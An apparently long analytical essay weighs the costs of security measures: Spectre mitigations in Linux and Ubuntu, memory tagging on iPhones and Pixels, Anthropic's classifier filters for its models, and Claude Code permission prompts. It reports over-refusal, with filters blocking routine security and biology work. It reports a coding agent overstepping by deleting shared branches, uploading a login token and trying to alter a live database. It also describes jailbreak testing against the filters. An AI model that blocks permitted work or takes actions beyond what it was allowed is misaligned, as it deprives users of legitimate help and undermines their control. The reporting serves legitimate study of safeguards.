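Developers add each new flaw they find to these groups, so an administrator's choice covers it automatically. According to Kaplan (2025), in *Documentation/x86*, the first and second rows are separate, as are the third and fourth, because Linux's developers control what runs inside the kernel but not other people's programs. They may make the kernel harder to attack, so the risk to it can change.

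The partial setting in the last row leaves SMT on, even for flaws that can't be fully stopped without turning it off. Seven years after the STIBP dispute, the default still follows Torvalds's view that users shouldn't lose that much speed unless they choose to.

A cloud provider rents virtual machines to strangers and may run two customers' machines on the same processor. Any customer could attack another, and the victim can't see or change the host's settings. When the provider decides which controls to turn on, it has to weigh a definite slowdown, which raises its own or its customers' costs, against a theft that might never be discovered. It has a reputation to protect, but providers have also hidden STIBP from customers, giving up protection to keep their machines fast.

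Someone who owns a computer and runs only trusted programs on it has much less to gain from these defences. The main untrusted code on such a computer is JavaScript from websites, and the kernel's documentation says that the flaws Linux defends against have generally not proved exploitable from browser sandboxes. It suggests that people with single-user systems consider turning off the first kind of protection. Both the slowdown and any theft affect only the owner, so the defences protect nobody else.

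A reader of Bruce Schneier's security blog reported keeping the defences on for a laptop used for browsing, but turning them off on powerful computers that never connected to the internet, where the reader saw speed differences of up to 30% (Schneier (2025), *Ubuntu Disables Spectre/Meltdown Protections*). Before the off switches improved, *Measuring the Impact of Spectre and Meltdown* (Prout, Arcand and colleagues (2018)) found that the slowdown was difficult to avoid even on dedicated supercomputing systems where security mattered less.

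### Ubuntu's graphics software

Schneier's post was about a 2025 agreement between Intel and Canonical, Ubuntu's developer, to leave out the Spectre defences built into Intel's Compute Runtime from future Ubuntu packages. The runtime lets programs use a graphics processor for general calculations, and removing its defences made such calculations up to 20% faster. The companies planned the change for Ubuntu 25.10.

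Ubuntu decided to disable the Spectre defences in its Intel graphics software on the grounds that the kernel already dealt with Spectre, and a second layer added too little security to justify the slowdown. The kernel's own defences stayed on. Slashdot's *Ubuntu To Disable Intel Graphics Security Mitigations To Boost GPU Performance* adds that Intel's own packages already left out the graphics defences, so Ubuntu's users had been running slower software with more protection than the version Intel distributed.

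The argument works only if the kernel's protection is present, because someone running a modified kernel without it would have neither layer. The Compute Runtime therefore warns such users when they build it, and Canonical advised them to build their own version with the defences on, according to *Ubuntu disables Intel GPU security mitigations, promises 20% performance boost*. Most games would gain nothing from the change, because they don't use the affected software.

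Removing a duplicate defence is easier to justify than removing the only one, which is what the stable kernels did with STIBP. But the two companies couldn't be sure that the layers overlapped completely, and accepted that some unknown risk might remain.

### Evidence of real attacks

Schneier agreed with Canonical and Intel, writing that such attacks are hard to get working and rarely easy to extract useful data with, and that attackers have much easier methods. *A Systematic Evaluation of Transient Execution Attacks and Defenses* had similarly rated the risk in 2018 as low for most users and the default software defences as probably sufficient.

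The attacks in the published research are mostly demonstrations. Moghimi took two weeks to build one that stole encryption keys from OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. SC Media reports that it worked between two virtual machines on the same processor. In principle, a cloud customer could steal another customer's keys this way if the two shared a core.

The shortage of known victims is weaker evidence than it looks. These attacks only read data. Moghimi says that Downfall looks much like an ordinary program and that standard antivirus software can't detect it. A company whose keys leaked this way might never find out how. The defences have also been on by default since 2018, which gives criminals a reason to use other methods. If many owners turned the defences off, criminals might find the attacks worthwhile, and the small number of known victims so far would be a poor guide to later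 attacks.

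## Memory tagging in phones

Memory tagging is built into new processors, whereas Linux's developers had to defend against Spectre on processors people had already bought. How much tagging slows programs depends largely on how well the chip's designers have prepared for it. It catches many out-of-range accesses, as well as many uses of freed memory, which bounds checks miss. Google helped develop it and in 2023 sold the first phones that officially supported it, but left it off by default. In September 2025 Apple announced that every iPhone 17 would have it on all the time.

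### How tags catch a bad access

Arm, whose processor designs most phones use, introduced its Memory Tagging Extension (MTE) in 2018. MTE divides memory into blocks of 16 bytes and gives each block a 4-bit tag, a number from 0 to 15. A pointer also carries a tag, in top bits that the address doesn't use. On every read or write, the processor compares the pointer's tag with the block's.

Suppose a program asks for 16 bytes to hold a user's name. The allocator, the code that hands out memory, gives that block and the pointer to it the tag 4. It gives the next block, which holds the user's permissions, the tag 1. If someone types 40 characters, the first 16 fit, but writing the 17th would use a pointer tagged 4 to reach a block tagged 1, so the processor reports an error and the system stops the program. The allocator also changes a block's tag when it reuses the memory, so an old pointer to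 the name will probably no longer match.

Each tag adds 4 bits to 128 bits of data, or 3.125%. Arm's reference design sets aside memory for all the tags a phone could need, which is about 370 MB on a phone with 12 GB.

A random tag matches by chance about one time in 16, so tagging catches about 94% of these errors. An exploit that needs two independent matches would work about one time in 256. Failed attempts crash the program, and the crash reports can lead its developers to the bug. *ARM MTE Performance in Practice (Extended Version)* (Noh, Wang and colleagues, 2026) argues that this would hurt the spyware trade in particular, because an exploit worth millions of dollars has to work silently on many phones to pay for itself.

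The allocator can improve the odds of catching simple overflows by always giving neighbouring blocks different tags. Android does this by default, according to Google's *Arm Memory Tagging Extension*, which leaves half of the tags available for each block. A pointer to freed memory would then match the memory's new tag about one time in eight. *Optimized Memory Tagging on AmpereOne Processors* (Kaushik, Madhav and colleagues, 2025) cites a Microsoft analysis of its own reported flaws. Tagging would always stop the overflows into a neighbouring block, which make up about 13% of those flaws, and usually stop another 53%.

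Attackers can also try to learn the tags. Apple's *Memory Integrity Enforcement* cites research that used speculative execution, as Spectre does, to find them on Pixel phones and bypass tagging in Chrome and the Linux kernel.

### Stopping at once or slightly later

In synchronous mode, the processor checks the tag before the read or write takes effect, so the 17th character never overwrites the user's permissions and the crash report shows which instruction was responsible.

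In asynchronous mode, the processor lets the write go ahead and records the mismatch. The operating system reads that record the next time the program calls the kernel, and stops the program. This is usually faster because the program doesn't wait for each check, but by then the write has already changed the permissions, and an attacker has a short time to use them. The crash report also lacks the address of the bad access, which makes the bug harder to find.

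Apple considered this gap unacceptable and wrote, "We would not implement such a mechanism." Noh and colleagues are less dismissive because a program generally has to call the kernel before it can send a message or change a file, so the system can still catch it before the damage spreads. They mention shared memory and timing leaks as exceptions.

Arm also offers an asymmetric mode, which checks reads synchronously and writes asynchronously. Noh and colleagues call this less than ideal for security because writes usually cause the corruption. In Consumer Reports' *Apple’s New iPhone Memory Protections Safeguard Devices Against Sophisticated Attacks*, a Google spokesperson says that Android uses this mode. The article describes the mode as favouring security on writes and speed on reads, but Google's documentation describes the reverse.

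### Apple's version

Apple's engineers studied MTE and decided it was too weak to use against attackers. For example, the processor didn't check accesses to untagged memory, where programs keep some of their settings. Apple worked with Arm on an enhanced specification, published in 2022, and then designed its own processors and system software around it. The effort took about five years.

The result, Memory Integrity Enforcement, protects the kernel and more than 70 other system processes on the iPhone 17 models and the iPhone Air, always in synchronous mode. Apple also includes it in Macs with the M5 processor. Apple's own team of attackers worked on the system from 2020 to 2025. They tried to rebuild exploits that spyware makers had used against earlier iPhones, replacing blocked steps with new bugs, but couldn't get any of them to work. Apple was testing its own product, though it had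 good reason to look for flaws before selling it.

Apple says it devoted "an extraordinary amount" of its chip resources to memory tagging, including processor area, processor speed and memory for tags. It gives no figures for these and says only that the effect on performance is minimal.

Apple reduced the number of tag checks by using them only where methods with less overhead don't work. Its allocators already keep different types of data in separate 16 KB pages, which protects large objects without tags. Tags separate small objects of similar types that share a page. Because its engineers knew which objects the system would tag, they could estimate how many checks a phone would make and design the processor to handle that number.

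A preliminary test of an M5 Mac by Noh and colleagues supports Apple's description. Synchronous tagging slowed nine standard programs by 2% on average and 12% at most, even though the researchers tagged every object. A compiler working on one large input slowed by 29%, but the slowdown fell to 8% when they left objects of 32 KB or more untagged, as several allocators do.

### Off by default on Android

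Google announced in 2019 that it would adopt MTE in Android, and the Pixel 8 was released with it in October 2023. Owners could turn it on in the developer menu, but Google's *Arm Memory Tagging Extension (MTE)* advises against this for normal use because the phone may become slower or less stable. In May 2025 Google introduced a single setting in Android 16 for people such as journalists and elected officials, which also turns on MTE on phones with the right hardware (*Advanced Protection*, 2025). Even with this setting on, MTE covers only a small part of the system, according to Keverenge's *Pixel 11 gains the missing security feature that held back GrapheneOS support* (2026).

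Google lets other phone makers decide whether to use memory tagging. Its *MTE configuration* recommends asynchronous tagging for a list of exposed system programs, such as Bluetooth. It recommends turning tagging off in the kernel of phones on sale, because kernel tagging slows phones significantly and many people think the kernel has too many bugs for a phone to stop every time tagging finds one. Google also tells phone makers that popular benchmark apps don't run with MTE, so benchmark scores should hardly change. Google evidently expected lower scores to discourage phone makers from using MTE.

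GrapheneOS, a security-focused version of Android, made the opposite choice on the same phones. It added memory tagging within weeks of the Pixel 8's launch, described the overhead as "extremely low", and later turned tagging on by default. It now uses it for the kernel and nearly every system process and built-in app.

In August 2026 Google launched the Pixel 11 with MTE disabled. GrapheneOS suspected that Google had removed the hardware to save money and told people not to buy the phone. Notebookcheck's *Leaked documents show Google planned and then cut a key Pixel 11* later described an internal Google slide from early in the chip's design, with "MTE support" crossed out in red.

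The explanation was at least partly wrong. Within days, GrapheneOS found that the chip still supported tagging and that new test firmware from Google had restored it, probably too soon for the complaint to have caused the change. By November GrapheneOS had tagging running on the phone. Simons (2026), in *GrapheneOS for Pixel 11 is almost here*, reports that tagging's overhead was similar to that on earlier Pixels. The crossed-out feature had belonged to a design that Google never used, according to GrapheneOS posts summarized in *GrapheneOS 支援 Pixel 11 的條件* (2026), which found no statement from Google about this. The December 2026 update made tagging available to Pixel 11 owners, three and a half months after the phone went on sale. Google still doesn't turn it on by default.

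### How much the Pixel slows down

Noh and colleagues measured tagging on each of the three kinds of core in a Pixel 8 and on AmpereOne, a server processor that offers only synchronous mode. They ran 12 standard programs with all of the memory from the allocator tagged:

| Core | Asynchronous, average | Synchronous, average | Synchronous, worst program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel 8, fastest | 8% | 56% | 564% |
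| Pixel 8, middle | 18% | 23% | 83% |
| Pixel 8, low-power | 8% | 14% | 32% |
| AmpereOne | | 10% | 43% |

The 56% comes mostly from a few programs that write to memory in tight loops. The Pixel's fastest core won't start a write until it has checked the tag for the previous one. Normally it would start the next write early and fix any problems later. The middle core is slower overall but doesn't have this restriction, so the researchers think a better design could remove it. Ampere, which makes AmpereOne, confirmed that a different fault caused that processor's worst result and said its next processor would fix it.

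On the newer programs used for the M5, AmpereOne slowed by 3%. The overhead of the same safety measure is therefore well below the supposed 10% limit on some processors and far above it on others. The Pixel's cores appear to use the MTE design that Arm supplies to chip makers, while Apple and Ampere design their own cores. Google could choose which cores to buy from Arm, but it couldn't easily change how they handle writes.

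These tests exaggerate the overhead a phone's owner would notice, because they keep a core fully busy and a phone is often idle. That may be why GrapheneOS could call the overhead extremely low on a processor that did so poorly in the tests, though it published no measurements with that announcement.

### Other phones and PCs

Other Android phone makers have been slower than Google to adopt memory tagging. In late 2023 a new MediaTek chip supported it, but Qualcomm's Snapdragon 8 Gen 3 didn't (PiunikaWeb, 2023), so phones built on the Qualcomm chip couldn't offer it. Qualcomm had added support by the time it released the Snapdragon 8 Elite Gen 5.

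Samsung had not used tagging as of April 2026, according to SamMobile (2026). That month Android Authority's *This useful Pixel memory safety feature could come to Samsung phones* reported that a Samsung security app contained text for an optional tagging switch, with the warning "This can reduce your phone's performance." Samsung's July 2026 list of that app's protections doesn't include the switch. iPhone buyers see no such warning. They get the slowdown and the new processor together, and they can't compare their phone with an identical one that has tagging off.

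Intel and AMD are planning memory tagging for PCs and servers. In Intel's announcement, *ChkTag*, Evangelista writes that the joint specification of the same name will add instructions that detect overflows and uses of freed memory. Software developers will be able to choose which individual memory accesses to check. Phoronix reported that Intel began preparing Linux for ChkTag during 2026, but the announcement gives no date for processors that support it. Intel's earlier bounds-checking hardware, MPX, also left the choice to developers, and few used it. ChkTag, however, has the support of both main PC processor makers.

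### Does owning the whole product explain the difference?

*Apple's memory safety work* (2025), a blog post by an engineer, describes Apple's approach as "currently possible for Apple". Apple designs the processor, writes the operating system and sets the phone's price. If tagging needs more chip area, Apple can decide that the protection is worth the cost and either accept a lower profit or charge customers more. It also knows that its operating system will use the hardware.

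In most of the Android market, several companies would have to agree to support memory tagging. A chip maker that spends area on fast tag checks can't be sure that any phone maker will turn them on. A phone maker that turns them on may end up with a phone that seems slower than a rival's with the same chip. Google can recommend settings to both, but it doesn't pay for the extra chip area in a Samsung phone or lose the sale if the phone seems slow.

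Servers have a similar problem. Kaushik and colleagues point out that a phone company controls tagging throughout its software, while each customer of a cloud provider would decide separately whether to use it. If one customer uses tags, the processor has to preserve them throughout memory, which could slow everyone else on the machine. Reserving 3% of the memory for tags would also leave the provider less to rent out. Ampere avoided that loss by storing tags in bits that servers normally use to correct memory errors.

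But the Pixel is a problem for this explanation. Google designs the phone's chip, develops Android and sets the price, yet it has left tagging off for most Pixel owners for three years, even though it had accepted some overhead from C++ bounds checks on servers it controlled. GrapheneOS turned tagging on by default without controlling the chip or the price, so a developer doesn't need to control the whole product to make the protection standard.

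Differences between the chips explain some of this. Apple could use synchronous mode everywhere because its processors handle it well, while Google would have faced a larger slowdown or weaker checks. This is partly the ownership argument again, since Apple designs its own cores and Google doesn't. But the chips can't be the whole explanation, because GrapheneOS uses memory tagging on Google's chips.

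Compatibility matters most for apps from other companies. Some apps store their own data in a pointer's top bits, and others have bugs that did no visible harm until tagging exposed them. Apple, Google and GrapheneOS all leave tagging off for most of these apps unless someone opts in. Apple can fix its own 70 processes, but if a popular banking app started crashing, Apple would have to wait for the bank to fix it. GrapheneOS lets users force tagging on for any app and says incompatible apps are uncommon, but its users may be more willing than most people to put up with a crash and change a setting.

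GrapheneOS users chose to install a different operating system for security, so a slower phone probably bothers them less. Most Pixel owners made no such choice and have less to gain from memory tagging. Notebookcheck argues that phishing and account theft threaten ordinary owners far more than the expensive exploits that tagging stops. Apple agrees that the vast majority of its customers will never face such an attack, but protects them all anyway. Differences between buyers can therefore explain GrapheneOS's default but not Apple's.

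Most likely, tagging becomes standard when the overhead is very low or when users have already decided that security comes first. Owning the whole product helped Apple reduce the overhead, but Apple still had to choose to devote five years and part of its chip to the problem. Since Apple is the only company to have done this in phones, it's hard to separate the effect of its structure from that of its managers' priorities.

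A Motorola phone may help separate them. GrapheneOS requires hardware memory tagging in any new device it supports, and has agreed with Motorola to bring its operating system to the Signature 27. It expects much better performance there than on the Pixel 11. If GrapheneOS can keep tagging on by default throughout the phone's system with little slowdown, separate companies will have achieved by agreement much of what Apple did by designing the chip, phone and operating system itself.

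## Filters that block dangerous requests to AI models

A phone with memory tagging compares two 4-bit numbers and stops the program if they differ. AI developers have no test that simple, because a question about a virus may come from a student, a vaccine researcher or someone planning an attack. Developers therefore use classifiers to estimate how dangerous each request and answer is. These filters use computing power on every request and block some harmless ones.

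Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has published figures for both the extra computing its filters need and the routine work they block. Between early 2025 and early 2026, it cut the extra computing for one filter from about 24% to about 1%. A few months later, it released a much more capable model with far broader filters, and some security researchers found that the model wouldn't help them with routine work.

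### How a classifier screens a conversation

Anthropic builds its filter from a list of rules in ordinary language, which it calls a constitution. The rules in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), for example, permit recipes for mustard but not for mustard gas. Anthropic uses Claude to write many imaginary requests and answers that follow or break the rules, then adds translated and reworded versions. It trains a smaller model on these examples to score how likely a text is to break the rules. It also trains the model on harmless questions written by a contractor, so that the filter blocks fewer harmless requests.

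The developer then chooses a threshold, and the filter blocks anything that scores above it. If a student's question about how vaccines work scores 2 out of 100 and a request for help making a disease more contagious scores 97, almost any threshold will separate them. But a researcher who asks how to grow a virus might score 60. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) notes that scientists who make live vaccines have to grow the pathogen they want to prevent. A threshold of 50 would block this researcher, but raising it to 70 would also let through an attacker who asks the same question. More training can help the classifier notice smaller differences between requests, but it can't help when both people send the same words.

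The filter also checks the answer while the model is writing it. If the score crosses the threshold partway through, the user doesn't get the rest. The classifier therefore has to process nearly everything that the main model reads and writes, which is why a simple version of this system uses so much computing power.

### The first system

In February 2025 Anthropic reported testing such a filter on Claude 3.5 Sonnet with 10,000 artificial attempts to get forbidden information. The filter reduced the share of attempts that succeeded from 86% to 4.4%, but it increased the computing needed to run the model by 23.7%. At that rate, a fleet of 10,000 fully busy servers would need 2,370 more. The overhead is more than twice the 10% level above which security measures tended not to be widely adopted.

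An earlier prototype was even less practical. It refused too many harmless questions and used too much computing power for Anthropic to offer it to customers, though outside testers spent more than 3,000 hours trying to get past it and none found a single approach that got it to answer all ten forbidden questions.

With the improved version, Claude's refusal rate rose by 0.38 percentage points, or 19 conversations, in a random sample of 5,000. Anthropic reports that the rise was not statistically significant. The sample was too small to rule out a true increase of zero or one twice as large as measured.

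*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), also from Anthropic, reports that this system's computing demands and refusals "limited the deployment viability" of the system, and describes an attempt to reduce both.

### A cheap check on everything

A language model calculates thousands of intermediate numbers for every token (a word or part of a word) and normally discards them. Cunningham and colleagues trained a probe that multiplies each of these numbers by a fixed weight, adds up the results, and converts the total into an estimate of whether the conversation is harmful.

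A probe uses very little computing because it reuses computations the main model has already done to process the text. For a model with 27 billion parameters, Cunningham and colleagues calculate that a probe needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters would need about 8 billion, or roughly 20,000 times as many. The filter uses a running average of the probe's scores so that one alarming word doesn't block a harmless answer.

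When the probe flags an exchange, the filter passes it to a second classifier, a small language model that reads the question and answer together. The filter combines the two scores, giving slightly more weight to the probe's, and blocks the exchange if the combined score is too high.

Cunningham and colleagues tested this on a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, from December 2025, without letting the filter block anything. Out of every million requests, the probe sent about 55,000 to the second classifier, and the whole system would have refused about 500. So about 99% of the exchanges the probe flagged would have gone ahead. Many false alarms from the probe are acceptable because each one only sends the exchange to the second classifier. According to the same paper, OpenAI also screens in two steps, starting with a fast classifier that checks whether the topic is biology.

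The researchers compared four designs. I have converted their rates to figures per million:

| Design | Computing, compared with the earlier design | Requests refused per million | Serious failures per million attempts by testers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier design: separate classifiers for requests and answers | 100% | 730 | 18.7 |
| One classifier that reads both together | 150% | 380 | 8.9 |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8% | 360 | 8.8 |
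| Probe, then a classifier | 3.5% | 500 | 5.1 |

A serious failure means that one approach got detailed answers to more than five of the eight forbidden questions. The last three rates come from only two, five and one of these failures, so it isn't clear that the final design is the safest of the three. All three probably do better than the earlier design, which had 13 serious failures.

The final design uses 3.5% as much computing as the earlier one. If the earlier design added 23.7%, the final one should add about 0.8%. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* gives a similar figure, roughly 1%, for traffic to Claude Opus 4.0. At 1%, the fleet of 10,000 servers would need about 100 more, which few companies would consider a serious obstacle.

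The new design reduced refusals by about a third, from 730 per million requests to 500. Anthropic reports an 87% drop because it compares the new rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% from 2025, which was measured differently. The 2025 figure was the increase in Claude's refusals in a small sample of conversations. The new figure, like the 730 per million for the earlier design, is the share of all requests that the filter flagged, including any it was right to flag.

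The fourth design in the table also refused more requests than the two intermediate designs. Moving from the third design to the fourth cut the remaining computing by seven-eighths but added about 140 refusals per million requests. Anthropic was evidently willing to refuse slightly more requests to make the filter use much less computing, though some of the difference in refusals may come from how the researchers set the thresholds.

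### One model with two sets of filters

These figures are for a filter aimed at chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Most people never ask about anything close to those subjects, so an average over all traffic is a poor guide to a chemist's experience. It also became a poor guide for other professions in June 2026, when Anthropic began to filter much more.

That month Anthropic released the same model under two names. Anyone could use Claude Fable 5, which had strong filters for cybersecurity and biology, but only a small number of trusted organisations could use Claude Mythos 5, which had fewer filters. Anthropic has kept this arrangement for later versions. Its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that the company can make Fable available to everyone because of its filters.

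Anthropic made the first filters broad on purpose. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a "safety margin", a range of probably harmless requests that the filter blocks so that it misses fewer dangerous ones. Anthropic made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch, and blocked almost everything in biology.

The alternative was to hold the model back until the filters were more precise, which Anthropic estimates would have taken weeks or months. Anthropic chose to wrongly block some requests rather than delay the release. People who wanted Fable for programming or finance benefited because they got it sooner, but the wrongly blocked requests mostly affected biologists. Red Hat's decision to accept slowdowns of up to 19% after Meltdown was similar in that both companies accepted a major drawback because the other choices looked worse.

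In most Claude applications, someone whose request is blocked still gets an answer, but from a less capable model. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* says that blocked cybersecurity requests go to Claude Opus 4.8 and blocked biology requests to Claude Opus 5. Companies that connect their own software to Fable have to set up this fallback themselves.

Fable and Mythos are the same model, so the difference between their test scores roughly measures how much ability the filters take away. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a programming test, Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports 55.8% for Fable 5.1 and 60.9% for Mythos 5.1, so Fable's score was about 8% lower. The filters presumably flagged some of the test's tasks as hacking. On a test of scientific research, Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3%, a gap small enough to be chance.

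### Complaints about blocked work

Security professionals had run into these filters before Fable. In April 2026 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 with classifiers that check requests for signs of hacking. The newsletter AppSec Santa (2026) reports that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, refused its request to explain how a worm stole login tokens, even though the worm targeted Claude Code users.

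The complaints grew when Fable 5 came out. SC Media's *Mythos-level Fable model released to public* quotes Valentina Palmiotti, who leads an IBM team that tests security by attacking systems. Palmiotti wrote that Fable rejected anything even loosely connected with security, including a request to read a blog post. Matt Suiche, another security specialist, said that asking it to "write secure code" triggered the filter. Varin Khera, a founder of the security firm SECStrike.ai, told SecurityWeek that terms from routine defensive work often sent requests to the weaker model, so professionals were "locked out of the model precisely when their work demands it most".

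Khera also told SecurityWeek that Anthropic had reported a false positive rate of roughly 5% for Fable 5 and that SECStrike.ai's own tests had set off the filters significantly more often, but gave no figure for those tests. seconds0 published the results of a small outside test by an unnamed author. Fable 5 blocked 43 of 120 multiple-choice exam questions, or 36%, while Opus 4.8 answered all of them. Fable 5 blocked all 15 questions on high-school biology, 11 of 15 on virology, and none on mathematics, philosophy or econometrics. The 36% depends on the mix of subjects, so it isn't an estimate for ordinary use. The biology result is believable because Anthropic said it had blocked nearly all of the subject.

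Anthropic had a reason to make the cybersecurity filter even stricter. Three days after the launch, the US government placed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after learning that Amazon researchers had got Fable to identify some software flaws despite its filters. The order barred foreign nationals from using the models. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality immediately, so it suspended both models for everyone.

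Anthropic found that several less capable models could identify the same flaws, and it considered the work routine and defensive. It still trained a new classifier, which blocked the reported method more than 99% of the time but also flagged harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable became available again the next day, after almost three weeks.

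Developers usually have an incentive to keep checks lenient, because a strict check causes trouble at once and an attack may never come. Those weeks reversed that incentive. Anthropic had just lost its most capable product because the government considered a filter too permissive. Complaints from blocked customers hurt business, but they don't take the product off the market. After such a loss, a developer will probably choose a filter that blocks too much, at least until it can build a better one.

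### How quickly the filters improved

In response to customers' complaints, Anthropic retrained the biology classifier in August 2026 with more detailed rules, after consulting experts inside and outside the company on them. In its tests, this cut the number of biology requests that went to the weaker model by about 85%. Questions about symptoms, lab results and schoolwork now mostly got through, but requests about virology, toxicology and the design of molecules still didn't.

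Fable 5.1 then reduced cybersecurity interventions per Claude Code session by about 60%. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that in Anthropic's early testing, Fable 5.2, released in November, had about 60% fewer cybersecurity blocks than Fable 5.1, 40% fewer biology blocks and 55% fewer blocks overall. If those two subjects accounted for all the blocks, about three-quarters of Fable 5.1's blocks were for cybersecurity.

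Together, these reductions would leave about 16% as many cybersecurity blocks as before Fable 5.1 (0.4 × 0.4) and about 9% as many biology blocks as at Fable 5's launch (0.15 × 0.6). These estimates are rough because Anthropic measured the reductions on different products. The roughly 5% that Khera quoted for Fable 5 would be 50,000 per million if it is a share of requests, compared with the weapons filter's 500 refusals per million, but Khera didn't say what it is a share of.

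Anthropic attributes part of the drop in blocks from Fable 5 to Fable 5.1 to a looser rule, but does not say how much. Fable 5.1's users may look for flaws in software, which Fable 5's filter blocked, but they still may not use the model to write programs that exploit those flaws. Security engineers benefit from fewer blocks whatever the cause, but loosening a rule gives up some protection, while a more accurate classifier can reduce blocks without giving up any. Anthropic says that Fable 5.2's safeguards are as robust as Fable 5.1's.

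The filters also burden Anthropic and its customers in ways other than blocking requests. In the month before Fable 5's launch, Anthropic doubled the number of people working on cybersecurity safeguards by moving staff from other teams. It also keeps Fable users' conversations for 30 days by default to look for misuse, which is a problem for companies that don't want outsiders to store their data. Anthropic has developed a system that does this monitoring on storage the customer controls, and until that system is ready, eligible customers can use Fable without the 30-day storage.

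### Who may loosen the filters

A Linux administrator can turn off every Spectre defence with one setting, but Fable's users have no such setting for its filters, for good reason. Turning off Spectre defences on a computer that nobody else uses mostly risks the user's own data, whereas turning off a filter against biological weapons puts other people at risk, and an attacker would be the first to do it. The developer therefore has to decide whom to exempt, and it needs some way to find out who its users are.

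Anthropic does this with verification programmes for cybersecurity and the life sciences. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes its general models' safeguards as blocking "most cyber work" and offers verified professionals three levels of access with fewer blocks:

| Level | Who can apply |
|---|---|
| Defense Access | organisations, and individuals with a paid plan |
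| Red Team Access | organisations only |
| Specialized Access | organisations only, after an in-depth review with the US government |

According to Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, applicants for an exemption must prove who they are, describe their security work and meet the security requirements for their level. Anthropic aims to answer within seven business days, and it may narrow or withdraw access later. It normally requires approved customers to let it keep their data so it can watch for misuse. It is more cautious with organisations that mainly serve the military, intelligence agencies or the police.

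This is a heavier burden than Fedora put on its packagers, who could exempt a program from hardening by adding a line to a file. Large security firms have staff who can handle the paperwork, but a volunteer who maintains a small piece of free software may decide it isn't worth the trouble. Individuals are also limited to the lowest level.

The programme also treats companies that sell security tools differently from Anthropic's own business. In October 2026 a firm could apply to use the less restricted models in a service run by its own staff, but Anthropic was not yet reviewing applications for products that customers operate themselves. Anthropic sells a code scanner, Claude Security, which runs on Mythos, and by November its business customers could use it without joining the programme. There is a safety argument for this, because Anthropic can watch its own scanner more closely than somebody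 else's, but the filters still put competitors at a disadvantage to Anthropic.

Many companies use Claude through Amazon, Google or Microsoft. The cybersecurity filters are on by default there too, and customers who want them loosened have to link their cloud account and apply to Anthropic's programme. The cloud company's systems can also limit who qualifies. The programme normally requires that people can review the filters' automatic warnings. Amazon's Bedrock service doesn't yet allow this, so only customers with a special arrangement for their data can join through Bedrock.

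Anthropic builds the filter, sets the default and pays for the computing. The blocked customers lose time and capability, while the main benefit goes to third parties who might otherwise be attacked. Anthropic may also lose some of these customers to a competitor, and its repeated reductions suggest that it takes this risk seriously. But a large company can tolerate losing a few security researchers as customers more easily than those researchers can do without the best model.

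### Models that anyone can download

Anthropic can filter requests to Fable because they have to pass through computers that Anthropic or its cloud partners control. A developer that publishes a model's weights can't do this, because anyone who downloads them can run the model on their own machine, where the developer never sees the requests. The developer could include a classifier with the download, but an attacker would not run it, so any lasting protection has to be in the model itself.

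Developers can attempt this by removing material about cyberattacks from the model's training data. Suppose a developer's previous model scored 30% on a hacking test, and its new model would score 90% if trained on everything but scores 80% without that material. The developer gives up 10 of the 60 points it would have gained, or a sixth of the improvement.

Removing training data adds no computing to each request, and nobody has to apply for an exemption or let the developer store their conversations. But it also rules out exemptions, so a company that wants to test its own network gets the same weakened model as a criminal. With Fable, the company could apply for access to Mythos.

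Losing the 10 points in this example is partly a drawback and partly the purpose, because the developer wants the model to be worse at attacking computers. It is hard to tell how much this would improve safety. A model that scores 80% may still be able to do most of what an attacker needs, and a skilled group could try to restore the missing knowledge with further training, though the effort and money required might deter some people.

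A developer that publishes weights also can't correct a mistake in copies people have already downloaded. When the US government objected to Fable's filters, Anthropic trained a new classifier in about two weeks and applied it to every user at once. If a downloadable model proves more dangerous than expected, its developer can release a safer version, but attackers can keep the old one.

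## Permission prompts in coding agents

Fable's users need Anthropic's approval to loosen its filters, but users of Claude Code could switch off one of its main safety measures, the permission prompt, themselves. Originally, the agent asked for permission before it ran a command or changed a file. By the summer of 2026, a quarter of interactive sessions were starting with these prompts off. In August, Anthropic began to replace them with an automatic check.

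### Asking before each action

A coding agent works directly on a programmer's computer, so its mistakes can do immediate damage. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* lists some from the company's own log. The agent misread an instruction and deleted branches (separate lines of work) from a shared code repository, uploaded an engineer's login token to an internal computing cluster, and tried to alter a live database. Each time, it was trying to help but did more than the user wanted.

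Permission prompts guard against this. Suppose a programmer asks Claude Code to fix a failing test. Under the original default, Claude Code could read the project's files freely, but it showed the programmer each proposed edit or command and waited for an answer.

Permission prompts use almost no computing, but they take up the user's attention. Anthropic says the prompts required dozens or hundreds of decisions a day. Someone who answers 100 prompts at ten seconds each spends about 17 minutes on them, or 3.5% of an eight-hour day. Waiting is a bigger problem, because if the programmer starts a long job and goes to lunch, the agent may stop at its first command and do nothing for an hour.

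Claude Code offered two ways to avoid permission prompts. One was a sandbox, which limits the files and network addresses that commands can reach, so that they can run without approval. Anthropic describes it as safe but high-maintenance, because users have to configure each new capability and anything that needs the network breaks the isolation. The other was an option called `--dangerously-skip-permissions`, which turns off every prompt without adding another safeguard. Anthropic recommends it only in isolated environments, such as a virtual machine with nothing valuable on it. This option was less safe than the sandbox but easier to use, because it needed no setup.

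### What users did with the prompts

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives figures for how people used the prompts:

| Behaviour | Share |
|---|---|
| Permission prompts that users approved | 97% |
| Users who had turned prompts off or chosen "don't ask again" for a shell command | 62% |
| Active command-line users who had written a rule to let some shell commands run unasked | 49.5% |
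| Interactive sessions that started with prompts off | 25% |
| Proposed plans that users rejected | 39% |

The share of users with such rules was growing by about one percentage point a week. Many of the rules let the agent run any Python or JavaScript program, which in practice lets it do almost anything.

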